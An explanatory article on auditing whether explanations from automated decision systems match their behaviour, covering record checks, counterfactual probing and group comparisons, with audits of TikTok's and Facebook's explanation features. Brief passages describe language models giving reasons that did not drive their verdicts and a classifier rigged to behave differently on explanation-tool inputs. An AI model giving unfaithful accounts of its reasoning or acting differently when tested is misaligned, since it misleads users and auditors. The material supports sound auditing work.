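# Checking whether an organisation's explanations match what its AI system does

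## What an explainability failure is and how it can be tested

An explainability failure occurs when an organisation or its automated system explains how the system makes decisions, and the explanation is false, leaves out a factor that mattered, or is too vague to check. Banks, employers, public agencies and online platforms use software to decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit, and which posts or adverts a person sees. Laws such as the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require many of them to tell people something about how they make those decisions. Such an account is a *stated explanation*. The decisions recorded in logs or seen by testers are the system's *observed behaviour*. The two can differ while the system appears to run normally, so finding a mismatch usually requires a deliberate comparison.

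### Forms of stated explanation

Some stated explanations describe a system in general, as when a lender's help page lists the kinds of data its credit model uses. Others give a reason for one decision, such as a line in a refusal letter. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, drew this distinction with credit scoring as their example. Before scoring anyone, a lender can describe the types of data it considers, the purpose of the score and the effect a score may have on interest rates. Only afterwards can it tell an applicant what her score was, which of her data counted and how much weight each item had. (If the model is simple and the lender publishes all of it, she can work out much of this in advance.)

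Language models have added another form of explanation, which is reasoning written by the model itself. A model that assesses a loan application can produce a verdict and several paragraphs of justification. The factors cited in the justification may not be the ones that affected the verdict, even though the text reads like a record of deliberation. Many models also write a working passage before the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that models acknowledge a hint in the question more often in the working passage than in the answer, so a tester has to specify which text counts as the explanation.

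The reasons given for a single decision can be wrong even when nobody is lying, because a separate tool often generates them. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, describes one common tool, LIME. To explain a decision, LIME runs the model on similar inputs, fits a much simpler model to the outputs and takes the reasons from the simpler model. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* points out that such after-the-fact explanations only approximate the model and are not guaranteed to be accurate or consistent.

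### False, incomplete or too vague

An invented lender's system refuses every applicant whose monthly debt repayments exceed 40% of monthly income and approves everyone else. A woman who earns £3,000 a month and repays £1,500 applies for a loan. Her ratio is 50%, so the system refuses her. She has worked for the same employer for six years, but the lender tells her by letter that it refused her because she has been in her job for less than a year.

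That explanation is false. An explanation can also fail by being incomplete, even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the lender allowed homeowners a ratio of 55% and the applicant rents. A letter that mentioned only her debts would be accurate, but it would omit that a homeowner with the same debts would have got the loan. If the lender wrote only that she "did not meet our lending criteria", the explanation would be too vague to check, because it fits any refusal.

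The distinction between false and incomplete explanations follows Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), who borrowed two terms from logic in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system ("the whole truth"). They built a music recommender that chose songs with 100 decision trees. For some participants, they made the explanation less sound by basing it on a single song feature. They made it less complete by showing participants only some of the listeners whose tastes had shaped the recommendations.

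Every short explanation omits something, and most omissions do no harm. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which is better for leaving out why forecasters expect a tornado. An omission becomes a failure when a change in the missing factor would have changed the decision.

### A correct and fair decision with a false reason

There is nothing wrong with the refusal itself, but the reason given for it is false. The system applied the lender's rule properly, and the applicant could not have kept up another repayment. Anyone with the same ratio would get the same answer, whatever their sex or ethnicity. This is why Phillips and colleagues treat explanation accuracy and decision accuracy as separate properties. An explanation can also be true when the decision is indefensible, as it would be if a lender refused everyone from one neighbourhood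 and told them so.

An explainability failure concerns only whether the explanation matches the system. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader notion of explanation failure that also includes wrong predictions by the model and misreadings by the user. Both can do damage, but detecting them takes different evidence. Checking a prediction requires the true outcome, and checking for a misreading requires asking the user.

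The false reason still harms the applicant. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, says in *What goes into an explanation?* that the purposes of giving reasons include letting people challenge a decision and change their behaviour to get a better one. The letter prevents her from doing either effectively. She will probably write to correct her employment date, reapply with the same debts and be refused again, when reducing her monthly repayments to £1,200 would have got her the loan.

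### The record check

A record check compares an explanation with facts already known about the case. For example, if a letter explaining a decision implies that the applicant started her job less than twelve months before she applied, six years of payslips from that job would contradict it.

The contradiction does not show where the error arose. The letter software may have attached the wrong phrase to a refusal that had nothing to do with employment. Alternatively, the lender's file may contain a wrong start date, and a system that did consider employment may have acted on it. In that event the letter would describe the system's reasoning faithfully, and the fault would lie in the data. A copy of the file separates the two possibilities. (At the invented lender, the file has the right date.)

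Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a false explanation can also pass. If the woman had changed jobs eight months earlier, her payslips would have matched the letter, but the letter would still have been false because the lender's rule ignores employment.

The same difficulty appears even with much richer records. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an AI agent that tunes optimisation software and explains the results of its changes. Of 60 explanations checked against the actual settings and raw logs, 45 were supported and nine were contradicted. The evidence was insufficient for the other six, in some cases because the agent had changed several settings together and credited the result to particular ones without isolating their effects. Logs cannot show which of those settings caused the result, so someone has to run the system again with only one thing changed.

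### Counterfactual probing

Counterfactual probing means changing one input, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the decision changes. A tester who could submit applications to the invented lender might try four versions of the woman's form, identical except for time in the job and monthly repayments. If the lender's reason for refusal is a short time in the job, the decisions should vary with that input.

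| Time in job | Monthly repayments | Decision if the letter is right | Decision the system makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | £1,500 | Approve | Refuse |
| 6 months | £1,500 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 6 years | £900 | Approve | Approve |
| 6 months | £900 | Refuse | Approve |

The second and third results agree with the letter, so a tester who ran only those two tests would have found no fault with it. The first result is evidence against the letter but is not conclusive, because an applicant can fail two requirements at once. Correcting one would then leave the refusal in place, and a letter that named only that one would be incomplete rather than false. The fourth result shows that the letter is false, because the system approves an application whose only defect is the applicant's short time in the job.

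Some explanations describe a change to the input that a tester can try. If the letter had told the applicant that repayments of £1,200 would have led to approval, a tester could resubmit the application with that figure. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies this test to language models. The model proposes an edit to the input, and the explanation counts as faithful if the edit reverses the model's prediction. When an explanation quotes evidence from a longer text, the tester can delete the quoted parts, or keep only those, and run the system again, as *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) does. If the quoted evidence drove the decision, the decision should stay the same when only that evidence is kept and tend to change when it is deleted.

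Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned the underlying idea into a measure. A faithful explanation, on their account, should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. They had 18 language models answer two-way questions, for example whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. For most of the questions, the similar case came from the same real dataset and differed in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

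(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 80% therefore scores one third. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations did carry information about their behaviour. But these scores are averages, and a single explanation can still mislead. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped.

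Probing also has limits. A language model's answer may vary between identical runs, so a single changed verdict can be noise, and testers need many pairs of inputs and a statistical test. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) add in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so the result depends on which queries the tester chooses. A system can also treat test inputs differently from real ones. Phillips and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers wrapped a classifier in extra code so that it gave its usual answers on ordinary data but different ones on the slightly altered inputs that explanation tools submit. This hid how it treated real cases.

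### The group comparison

A group comparison tests whether decisions, taken together, differ between groups. Usually these are protected groups, people who share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law forbids discrimination. One letter concerns one person, so the test applies only if the lender relies on the same reason generally. If it does, it should refuse men and women with the same time in the job equally often. If it refused 300 out of 1,000 women and 200 out of 1,000 men, matched for time in the job, that would contradict the explanation, provided the gap is too large to be due to chance.

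Such a gap would not show that the lender uses sex, because the women might have heavier debts. The next step is to compare men and women who also have the same debt ratio. If the gap closes, debt, or something that accompanies it, is a likely candidate for the missing factor. If the gap remains, something else linked to sex is still affecting the outcome. The comparison cannot show whether a debt rule that falls harder on women is fair.

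Whether to adjust a group comparison for other factors depends on the claim being tested. If a lender advertises equal approval rates for men and women, the unadjusted rates can refute it. Testing a lender's claim that it judges only by certain factors requires comparing people who are alike in those factors. The ICO guidance includes a "fairness explanation", which should show a person that the organisation did not treat them differently from others like them, and a group comparison is the natural way to test this.

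It is a poor test of the invented letter. If men and women at this lender have similar debts, the system might refuse 250 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, and the false reason would pass the test. Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its reasoning.

### Who has the access

The applicant can do the record check herself with her payslips and, ideally, a copy of the lender's file. In the European Union, the GDPR gives her the right to access her data. She seldom has what she would need to run the other tests.

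Probing a system requires black-box access, which is the ability to submit inputs and see the decisions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often work with this access alone. On a social media platform, they can create sock puppets, which are test accounts whose whole history they know. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) recommends the same technique to regulators, alongside code audits and user surveys. Credit is harder to probe from outside because submitting an altered application means making a false statement to a lender. The law can also deter honest researchers. Consumer Reports (2022) found that anti-hacking and intellectual property laws leave them afraid of lawsuits.

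To compare groups, a tester needs logs of many decisions and some way of knowing who belongs to which group. The organisation has the logs. A regulator may be able to demand them or go further. According to a passage quoted in SCL's *Automated decisions based on profiling*, a data protection authority that suspects an organisation's account is wrong can have the organisation demonstrate how the system processes personal data. Independent auditors depend more on the organisation's goodwill. *Access Denied* (2025) concludes that they can rarely get broad access to both a system and the organisation behind it.

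None of the three tests strictly requires access to the model itself, but access makes them easier to run and can settle questions they leave open. For example, anyone who read the invented lender's code would see that time in the job is not an input. The rules a large neural network follows are harder to find, but Casper and colleagues argue that inspecting its internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent, whereas a finite set of queries can only show that one is present. Normally only the organisation's own technical staff have this access, so outside tests usually examine only the model's behaviour. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Can AI Judge You?*, their audit of language models that screen job applicants. They checked whether the models' reasons agreed with the CVs and with the rules in force, and they state that such agreement does not establish what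 the model computed internally.

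## TikTok's reasons for recommending videos

TikTok is a short-video app with more than a billion monthly users. Its home screen, the For You feed, plays one video after another, and a ranking system picks them. In December 2022 the company began to explain the picks. According to TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022), a user opens the share panel on a video and taps a question mark called "Why this video" to see a list of reasons. Some concern what the user has done, such as videos watched, liked or shared, comments posted, and searches. Others concern the accounts a user follows, or what is recent or popular in the region. (Meta already had something similar for adverts.)

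Reasons of the first kind are statements about the user's own past, so in principle anyone can run a record check on them, but in practice this is hard. A reporter for dot.LA tried the feature and found that TikTok explained some videos and not others. For a sangria recipe, it gave the reasons "you shared similar videos" and "this video is popular in your country". The reporter did send recipes to friends, so the first reason looked right, but the reporter could not check it further. Few people remember every video they have shared or commented on. A regular user has usually done most of the things on TikTok's list at some point, so even a reason picked at random would often seem plausible, which is probably why wrong reasons attracted so little notice.

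### An account that had never commented

Sock puppets avoid relying on people's memory of what they did. A script opens a new account, scrolls through the feed and does only what the researchers programmed, so they have a complete log of its behaviour. The scripts can be simple. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) ran five bots through 1,000 videos each. One skipped every video, one watched every video to the end, and one did either with equal probability. The other two also liked half the videos and followed half the creators.

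Three members of that team, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), tested the explanations in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*. They used sock puppets, which are automated accounts, to collect a large set of recommended videos and any reasons TikTok gave for recommending them. Some accounts only viewed videos, while others liked, shared or followed. The researchers assessed the accuracy and comprehensiveness of the reasons by comparing them with the account's behaviour and the video's metadata.

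The explanations always included some generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country. Such a reason may well be true, but it applies to every popular video and tells the user little about why this one appeared. Many of the personal reasons did not match what the accounts had done. In the clearest case, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment.

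That reason is correct only if the account commented on at least one video, that video resembles the recommended one, and the comment contributed to the recommendation. A researcher needs a definition of "similar" to test the second condition and some knowledge of the ranking system to test the third. But the log contains no comments, so the reason is incorrect and the researcher doesn't need to test the other two conditions.

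Most reasons are harder to refute. If an account has liked fifty videos and TikTok tells it "You liked similar videos", whether that is true depends on how similarity is measured. One measure used by Mousavi and colleagues counts two videos as similar if they share a hashtag. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of measure matters. They compared the feeds of accounts in the United States with those of accounts elsewhere. On a strict measure, the proportion of hashtags that two videos share, the American feeds were 25–38% similar to one another, and most comparisons involving accounts abroad gave figures about a tenth as high. When a single matching or partly matching hashtag was enough, the figures were 80–90% and about 65% respectively.

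The log does not show why TikTok recommended the videos, which could have been because of viewing time, location, popularity or chance. Many of the recommendations may have had no personal reason. Using data donated by real users, Vombatkere and colleagues estimated that only 30–50% of the first thousand videos shown to a user reflected that user's interests. The system was trying things out with the rest. An honest explanation for one of those videos would be that TikTok was testing whether the user liked it.

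### Innocent readings

TikTok does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. There are still several things it could say in its defence.

Social Media Today noted that the panel introduces its list with the words "may include", which makes the explanation less definite. That hedge is fair for causes, since it is hard to say how much one comment contributed to a ranking, but TikTok can look up whether the account has ever commented, so it has little reason to hedge about that. If users should read the line as "perhaps you commented on similar videos", the explanation is no longer false but too vague to check.

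A crude template could also be responsible. TikTok's launch post groups watching, liking, sharing, commenting and searching under one heading, "user interactions". The software may detect that an account has interacted with similar videos, then pick a phrase from that group without checking which interaction it was. Or perhaps the ranking system predicts how likely a viewer is to comment, and whoever wrote the phrase described the prediction as a past event. These are guesses. If either is right, the error was careless rather than deliberate, but the account's owner has still been misinformed. Someone who trusted the panel and wanted fewer such videos would try to stop commenting, which in this case would change nothing.

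Finally, TikTok's records might have been wrong, in which case the panel would be repeating a data error. A request for the account's data under the GDPR could show whether they were. Mosnar and colleagues made such requests for their own bots in 2025 and found the opposite fault, with likes and follows missing for most accounts, though the watch histories were almost exact. The same happened with ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected.

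Missing records cannot explain why TikTok would cite a comment that the account never made. But they do make it harder to show that an explanation is incomplete. Suppose a bot on the website likes every cooking video and TikTok never gives liking as a reason. TikTok may have omitted a real reason, or the likes may never have reached the ranking system. A researcher's log is therefore most reliable as evidence of what the account did *not* do.

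### How quickly the findings expire

Mosnar and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the findings of older TikTok audits still held. They ran bots in pairs in January and February 2025. In a typical test, both bots watched the same number of videos over four sessions about a day apart, and one also did something extra, such as following creators. A difference between their feeds beyond the usual noise would suggest that the extra action caused it.

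*An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) found that following a creator affected the feed most, ahead of viewing time and likes. In the rerun, viewing time came first and following second, while likes had a clear effect only when the bot liked videos on consistent themes. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were also less alike, at about 10% similar compared with about 35% in the earlier study.

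Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Mosnar and colleagues repeated some of the tests with new accounts and reached the same conclusions. But that doesn't mean TikTok rewrote its algorithm. The videos in circulation had changed, and the researchers had to alter the method because the bots in the earlier study had looked for videos about a sports event taking place at the time, which TikTok was very unlikely to recommend by 2025. The missing follows could also have affected the results. If the website no longer passes follows to the ranking system, following would seem to have less effect even if the system gave it as much weight as before.

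Repeating an audit also took a lot of work, about nine person-months for the rerun. The code for one earlier study lacked essential parts, and the link to the code for another was broken. About one video in four was now an advert, and the structure of TikTok's web pages changed several times while the bots were running. TikTok banned five bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned them so fast that the researchers gave up. Some audits can't be repeated at all because the conditions they studied no longer exist. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 sock-puppet experiments that depended on the mix of videos in that campaign.

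The rerun borrowed a similarity measure from the explanation audit but did not cover "Why this video", so the 34% is a historical figure for one account. The rate today could be zero or higher than 34%. TikTok did repeatedly give that account a false reason, but a regulator who wanted to know whether the company had fixed the fault would need a new audit.

### Copying an account's history

Counterfactual probing is also difficult because two bots running the same script soon see different videos. Each feed depends on what the account has watched, so the bots' watch histories grow less alike over time. After a few hundred videos, a difference between their feeds might come from the action being tested or from their different histories.

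Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used a method they call cloning to give several accounts the same viewing history. They ran the mobile app on simulated phones and recorded the messages it sent to TikTok about which videos an account had watched or skipped. They then rewrote those messages to look as if they came from a new account, and sent them to TikTok again. The new account acquired the old one's viewing history without playing any videos.

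To check that cloning worked, the researchers made four clones of an account that had been watching cooking videos. They requested the next 200 videos for each account without reporting any viewing back to TikTok, because scrolling through the feeds would have altered them. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, with differences within the noise, and far more than three fresh accounts did. Cloning does not make feeds identical, because the system has a random element. It also copies only what an account did in the For You feed, not its searches.

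The team used clones to test TikTok's "Not interested" button. TikTok stated in its 2022 post that its ranking adjusts for things users say they are not interested in, but some users had said in earlier interviews that the button did not work. In a first trial, the team ran six clones of an account with a history of watching cooking videos through 200 videos each, with two clones for each of three behaviours. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that watched each one and then marked it "Not interested". The last figure was not statistically different from that for an account with no history.

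The comparison between 30.5% and 4.75% best isolates the button's effect, because both sets of clones watched the cooking videos and only one set pressed the button. It supports TikTok's general statement. The main experiment extended the test to fitness and sports betting, with five runs per topic. In each run, an account built up an interest by searching for the topic and watching 25 of the results, then watching every video on the topic among 200 in its feed. Over the next 200 videos, clones of the account either skipped videos on the topic or marked them "Not interested". Half of the clones then went back to watching the topic for a final 200 videos. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when one of these clones received significantly more videos on the topic than its twin, which had kept signalling disinterest.

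| Topic | Videos on the topic in the first 200 | Same, for an account that skipped everything | Runs in which "Not interested" beat skipping | Runs with a relapse after skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 89 | 17 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fitness | 76 | 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 89 | 3 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Relapses were rarer after "Not interested" than after skipping, but they did occur. The experiment can't quite establish that TikTok retains an old interest and brings it back, because an account with no past interest in cooking would also get more cooking videos once it started watching them, and the final phase had no such account for comparison. The significance tests also slightly overstate the evidence, because they treat 400 videos from two accounts as independent observations, when videos in the same feed depend on one another.

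### Using clones to test a reason

Kaplan and colleagues tested a control, but their method would also work for explanations. To check the explanation "You commented on similar videos", a tester could make several clones of one account and have them all watch the same kind of cooking video, but only half would comment on the videos. The tester would then compare how often cooking videos appeared in the two groups' feeds, and how often TikTok gave commenting as the reason.

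If the reason appeared equally often in both groups, its appearance would not depend on comments. If it appeared only for the clones that commented, but their feeds contained no more cooking than the others', it would pass a record check because those accounts had commented. Yet the comments would have made no detectable difference to how much cooking TikTok recommended. The 2024 audit could not have detected that kind of error.

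The test could easily miss small effects. With 400 videos in each group and cooking at about 30% of the feed, the shares would have to differ by more than eight percentage points to pass the 99% significance test that Kaplan and colleagues used. The tester would also have to open the share panel to read the reasons, and TikTok might treat this as a sign of interest. Kaplan and colleagues avoided pressing "Share" because of this risk. Opening the panel equally often in both groups would reduce the problem.

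Reasons about viewing would be easier to test, because cloning an account copies its viewing history directly. To test "You watched similar videos", the tester could replay an account's full history on one set of clones, and replay it on another set with the relevant views changed to skips. The comparison would only show whether those views affect the feed as a whole. Clones with the same history still receive different videos, so a video's absence from one clone's feed is very weak evidence about why the original account got it.

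## Facebook's reasons for showing adverts

TikTok's personal reasons concern what the user has done, so researchers who control the account can check them. Facebook's reasons for showing an advert mostly concern what the advertiser asked for, and the person who sees the advert has no record of that. Researchers can get this record by buying the adverts themselves.

### How an advert reaches a user

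An advertiser first tells Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, whom it wants to reach. It can choose people by age, sex, place or interests, or upload a list of its customers' email addresses. Meta then decides who within that audience sees the advert. Each time someone is due to see an advert, Meta runs an auction among those aimed at that person. According to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), the result depends on each advertiser's bid and on a prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy. Instagram's help page also lists the advertiser's choice of audience and the auction as the two factors that affect who sees an advert.

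Meta's selection can greatly affect who sees an advert. To isolate this effect, researchers buy adverts in pairs, which lets them rule out the advertiser's targeting as the cause of any difference in who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes earlier tests of this kind, which found that delivery was skewed by sex and race. Such a skew can arise even when the advertiser favours no group.

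Facebook launched its "Why am I seeing this ad?" button in 2014. Until 2023, the explanation it showed covered the advertiser's targeting but not the ad auction.

### Adverts with known targeting

*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) compared Facebook's explanations with targeting the researchers had chosen themselves. Thirty-five of the researchers' colleagues and relatives agreed to install a browser extension that recorded the adverts they saw on Facebook and the explanation for each. The researchers then bought adverts aimed at these volunteers, recommending a holiday in Saarbrücken or Nice. To reach so few people, they bid about three times the suggested price and uploaded contact lists that included the volunteers. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, and the researchers collected 254 explanations from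 14 people.

In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted only people who had two or three particular attributes at once. Facebook never revealed more than one of them. Its explanation began "One reason you're seeing this ad", which at least implied that there were others. But the omission mattered, because someone without an unmentioned attribute would not have been in the audience.

Facebook seemed to follow a fixed rule in choosing which attribute to reveal. If the attributes were of the same type, it gave the most common one. For example, it gave video games as the reason for an advert aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million). The researchers ran 23 campaigns of this kind and found no exceptions. If the types differed, demographic attributes took precedence, followed by interests, then the advertiser's own customer data, then behaviour.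 The evidence for this order is uneven, with 38 campaigns showing interests ranked above customer data but only four showing customer data ranked above behaviour.

The most common attribute is usually the least informative, and an advertiser who knew the rule could exploit it. The Conversation gives the example of an advertiser looking for people with incomes below $20,000, who could add the requirement that they be "interested in Facebook". That would exclude almost nobody, but Facebook would be more likely to show it as the reason. (By the order above, the decoy would have to be of the same type as the hidden attribute, or of a type that takes precedence over it.)

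Facebook also suggested a reason that the advertiser had not used. In 65 campaigns the researchers chose no location, yet every explanation said that the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near a named place, which was wherever the recipient was. Andreou and colleagues class these explanations as misleading rather than incorrect, because the location came after the words "There may be other reasons". They did not think Facebook did this on purpose. Still, as with TikTok's "may include", Facebook had little need to hedge, because it had the campaign settings.

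Fourteen people are enough to show that explanations can leave out targeting, because showing that takes only one clear case. The sample is too small to establish the selection rule, which Andreou and colleagues present as a likely pattern.

The omissions were hard to notice because users couldn't see how an advert was targeted, and advertisers had little occasion to see the explanations Facebook gave users. The browser extension recorded 26,173 adverts, and none of their explanations contained more than one definite attribute. Since advertisers often combine several, this suggested that Facebook was omitting some, but only the researchers' own campaigns could prove it.

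These findings describe a version of the tool that Facebook has since replaced. In March 2019, Sethuraman (2019) announced in *Why Am I Seeing This?* that the tool would give more detail about uploaded customer lists, such as when the advertiser had uploaded the information. In July, Thulasi (2019), a Facebook product manager, wrote in *Understand Why You're Seeing Certain Ads* that the tool had previously highlighted "one or two of the most relevant reasons" and would now show more of the interests and categories behind a match. The phrase "most relevant" is hard to reconcile with a rule of favouring the most common attribute. Thulasi attributed the change to feedback from users and did not mention the study.

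### When software chooses the audience

*Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) also describes changes to the system itself. Between 2022 and 2024, Meta removed thousands of targeting categories after legal settlements over discrimination in job and housing adverts and public pressure over political ones. Apple's privacy rules had meanwhile reduced the data available to Meta. Meta introduced Advantage+ audience, which lets an advertiser leave most of the targeting blank. Meta's models then choose who sees the advert, using past purchases, browsing and the responses of similar users.

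In 2018, the owner of a hypothetical nursery limits its advert to the 4,000 parents of toddlers living nearby, and Facebook shows it to 2,000 of them. An explanation that lists the owner's criteria accounts for nearly all of the narrowing from about 200 million American users to those 2,000 parents. In 2024, the owner asks only for people aged 18 or over living in the United States, and Meta's models find much the same 2,000 parents. Facebook still builds its explanation from the owner's criteria, which now account for very little of the narrowing.

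The new explanation is true and lists everything the owner chose, so anyone comparing it with the campaign settings would find no discrepancy. But it fits almost every adult on American Facebook, and therefore no longer explains why these parents saw the advert. This kind of explanation was adequate when the owner chose the audience, but that decision is now made elsewhere.

Castleman and Korolova hypothesise that this happened at Meta. Facebook had built its explanations and controls around categories chosen by advertisers. If an advertiser no longer specifies an interest in parenting, the explanation cannot mention one, and there may be nothing to switch off when a user asks to see fewer adverts about parenting.

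### Testing the "See less" control

Facebook's settings let users mark an advert topic "See less". Facebook promised on its help page that "you won't get as many ads about that topic", though some might still appear. It also said that advertisers could no longer target the user by an interest in the topic. In early 2024 Castleman and Korolova tested this with 201 American users. They assigned the topic of parenting to 110 people with young children, and body weight control to 91 people who had dieted and exercised.

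The participants shared adverts from their feeds in three rounds about a week apart, eight in the first round and seven in each of the others. At the start of the second round, the researchers asked a randomly chosen half of each topic group to mark their topic "See less". Forty-six people did so for parenting and 28 for weight control. The researchers scored each advert 0 if unrelated to the topic, 0.5 if somewhat related and 1 if related, then averaged the scores.

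| Topic and group | Round 1 (before) | Round 2 (just after) | Round 3 (a week later) | Change, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 10.8% | 13.9% | −2.4 points |
| Parenting, control | 13.0% | 12.3% | 19.1% | +6.1 points |
| Weight control, "See less" | 3.8% | 6.0% | 11.4% | +7.6 points |
| Weight control, control | 2.9% | 12.0% | 16.1% | +13.2 points |

The people who marked "See less" did better than the control group by 8.5 percentage points for parenting and 5.6 for weight control. Neither difference was statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level the researchers used. If "See less" had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 23% of the time for parenting and 13% for weight control (p = 0.229 and 0.129).

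Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, but these figures are not strong enough to show that. They give no confidence intervals, and the data are noisy because each round has only seven adverts, so a single related advert changes a participant's score by 14 points. The study detected no effect, but a moderately useful control could have produced the same results.

Weight-control adverts probably increased in both groups because the researchers had asked most participants to visit the websites of companies such as WeightWatchers, which report visits to Meta. They asked this of people who had seen no adverts on their topic in the first round, who made up 79 of the 91 people in the weight-control group and 62 of the 110 in the parenting group. Facebook had promised fewer adverts on a topic without making an exception for people who browse such sites, but the visits made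 the test harder for Facebook to pass.

The control also seemed to work less well for some people. Among those who marked parenting, the average score of women aged 25 to 45 rose from 15.5% to 18.3%, while everyone else's fell from 18.7% to 4.1%. That difference remained significant at the 10% level after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.085). There was no comparable difference for weight control.

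### Local adverts with national explanations

The same participants supplied the 3,868 explanations attached to their adverts. Castleman and Korolova picked out adverts that were plainly local because they named a town, offered a local service such as health care, or gave a local phone number or address. One would expect the explanation for such an advert to include a local target or something the user had done, such as visiting the business's website.

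For 67% of the local adverts, the explanation gave only generic criteria, such as being over 18 and living in the United States. A further 17% cited an interest and 16% cited activity. The coding had no separate category for explanations that named a town, so some of the explanations citing an interest or activity may also have lacked a local target. Most of the 222 adverts on the two test topics in the last round also had generic explanations. Someone who had marked parenting "See less" and still got an advert for nappies would usually have learned nothing about why they were shown it.

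One would expect this if Advantage+ were choosing the audience and the explanation listed only what the advertiser had entered. But Meta does not disclose which adverts use Advantage+, and Castleman and Korolova acknowledge that they "cannot reliably tell" whether it was responsible. They had no adverts known to use it and no comparable sample from before its launch. Their coding also closely follows the advertiser's criteria, so it may leave out anything Facebook said about its own models.

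Meta's explanations sometimes give a vague location even when the advertiser chose a precise one. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) looked in Meta's public advert library for Instagram adverts that users in Germany had seen. For 17% of the matched adverts, the library gave a more precise location than the explanation did. One advertiser had targeted the city of Bielefeld, while the explanation mentioned the user's stated place of residence and people whose main location was Germany. If the same happened in the United States, this, rather than Advantage+, could be why some of the local adverts had generic explanations.

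A direct test would combine the methods of the 2018 and 2024 studies. Researchers could buy the same local advert twice, once targeting a town and once leaving the targeting to Advantage+, and collect the explanations from volunteers who saw each version. If the explanations were generic only for the second version, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis.

Buying an advert to check Facebook's explanations reveals less than it did in 2018. A buyer who lets Meta choose the audience knows that she set no criteria herself, but not which ones Meta's models used. She can still detect when an explanation wrongly attributes a criterion to her. Benzaamia and colleagues bought a YouTube campaign in France, chose only the location and switched on automatic optimisation. Google's public advert repository also listed demographic information and contextual signals, and attributed all three criteria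 to the advertiser. Either Google's software added the other two criteria and the repository wrongly attributed them to the advertiser, or they were not used and the entry was false.

### Meta's later changes

Meta updated its explanations while the system changed. A year before the "See less" study, Pavón (2023), a Meta director, announced in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* that "Why am I seeing this ad?" would also summarise, by topic, how a user's activity on and off Meta's services "may inform" the models that choose adverts. Pavón said that outside privacy experts had asked for more openness about machine learning. Meta extended the update to different parts of Instagram between October 2023 and April 2025.

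The addition addresses the right part of the process, but only in general terms. A user may learn that she has interacted with adverts about travel, but not which ones, or whether those interactions affected Facebook's decision to show her this advert. Benzaamia and colleagues traced the change through 38,011 Facebook explanations shown to volunteers in Germany between September 2017 and March 2025. The early explanations gave specific attributes, such as an age range and a city. From 2023, they separated the advertiser's choices from Meta's inferences, which made it clearer who had decided what. But details such as employer and education disappeared, and Facebook no longer specified where the data came from.

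The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to tell users the main parameters behind each advert. Benzaamia and colleagues rated 98.6% of Facebook's recent explanation texts as precise, meaning they gave a specific value such as "aged 18–24". "Living in Germany" also counts as precise, so a precise explanation can still be almost useless. About 89% of the texts concerned demographics, time or location, although gaps in the data collection make that figure uncertain. The researchers add that outsiders can hardly verify whether explanations on any platform are accurate, because verification depends on what the platform discloses. *Behind the Feed* (2026), a survey of 210 notices and controls on six social media platforms, likewise found that users could often read them but had limited ways to verify them.

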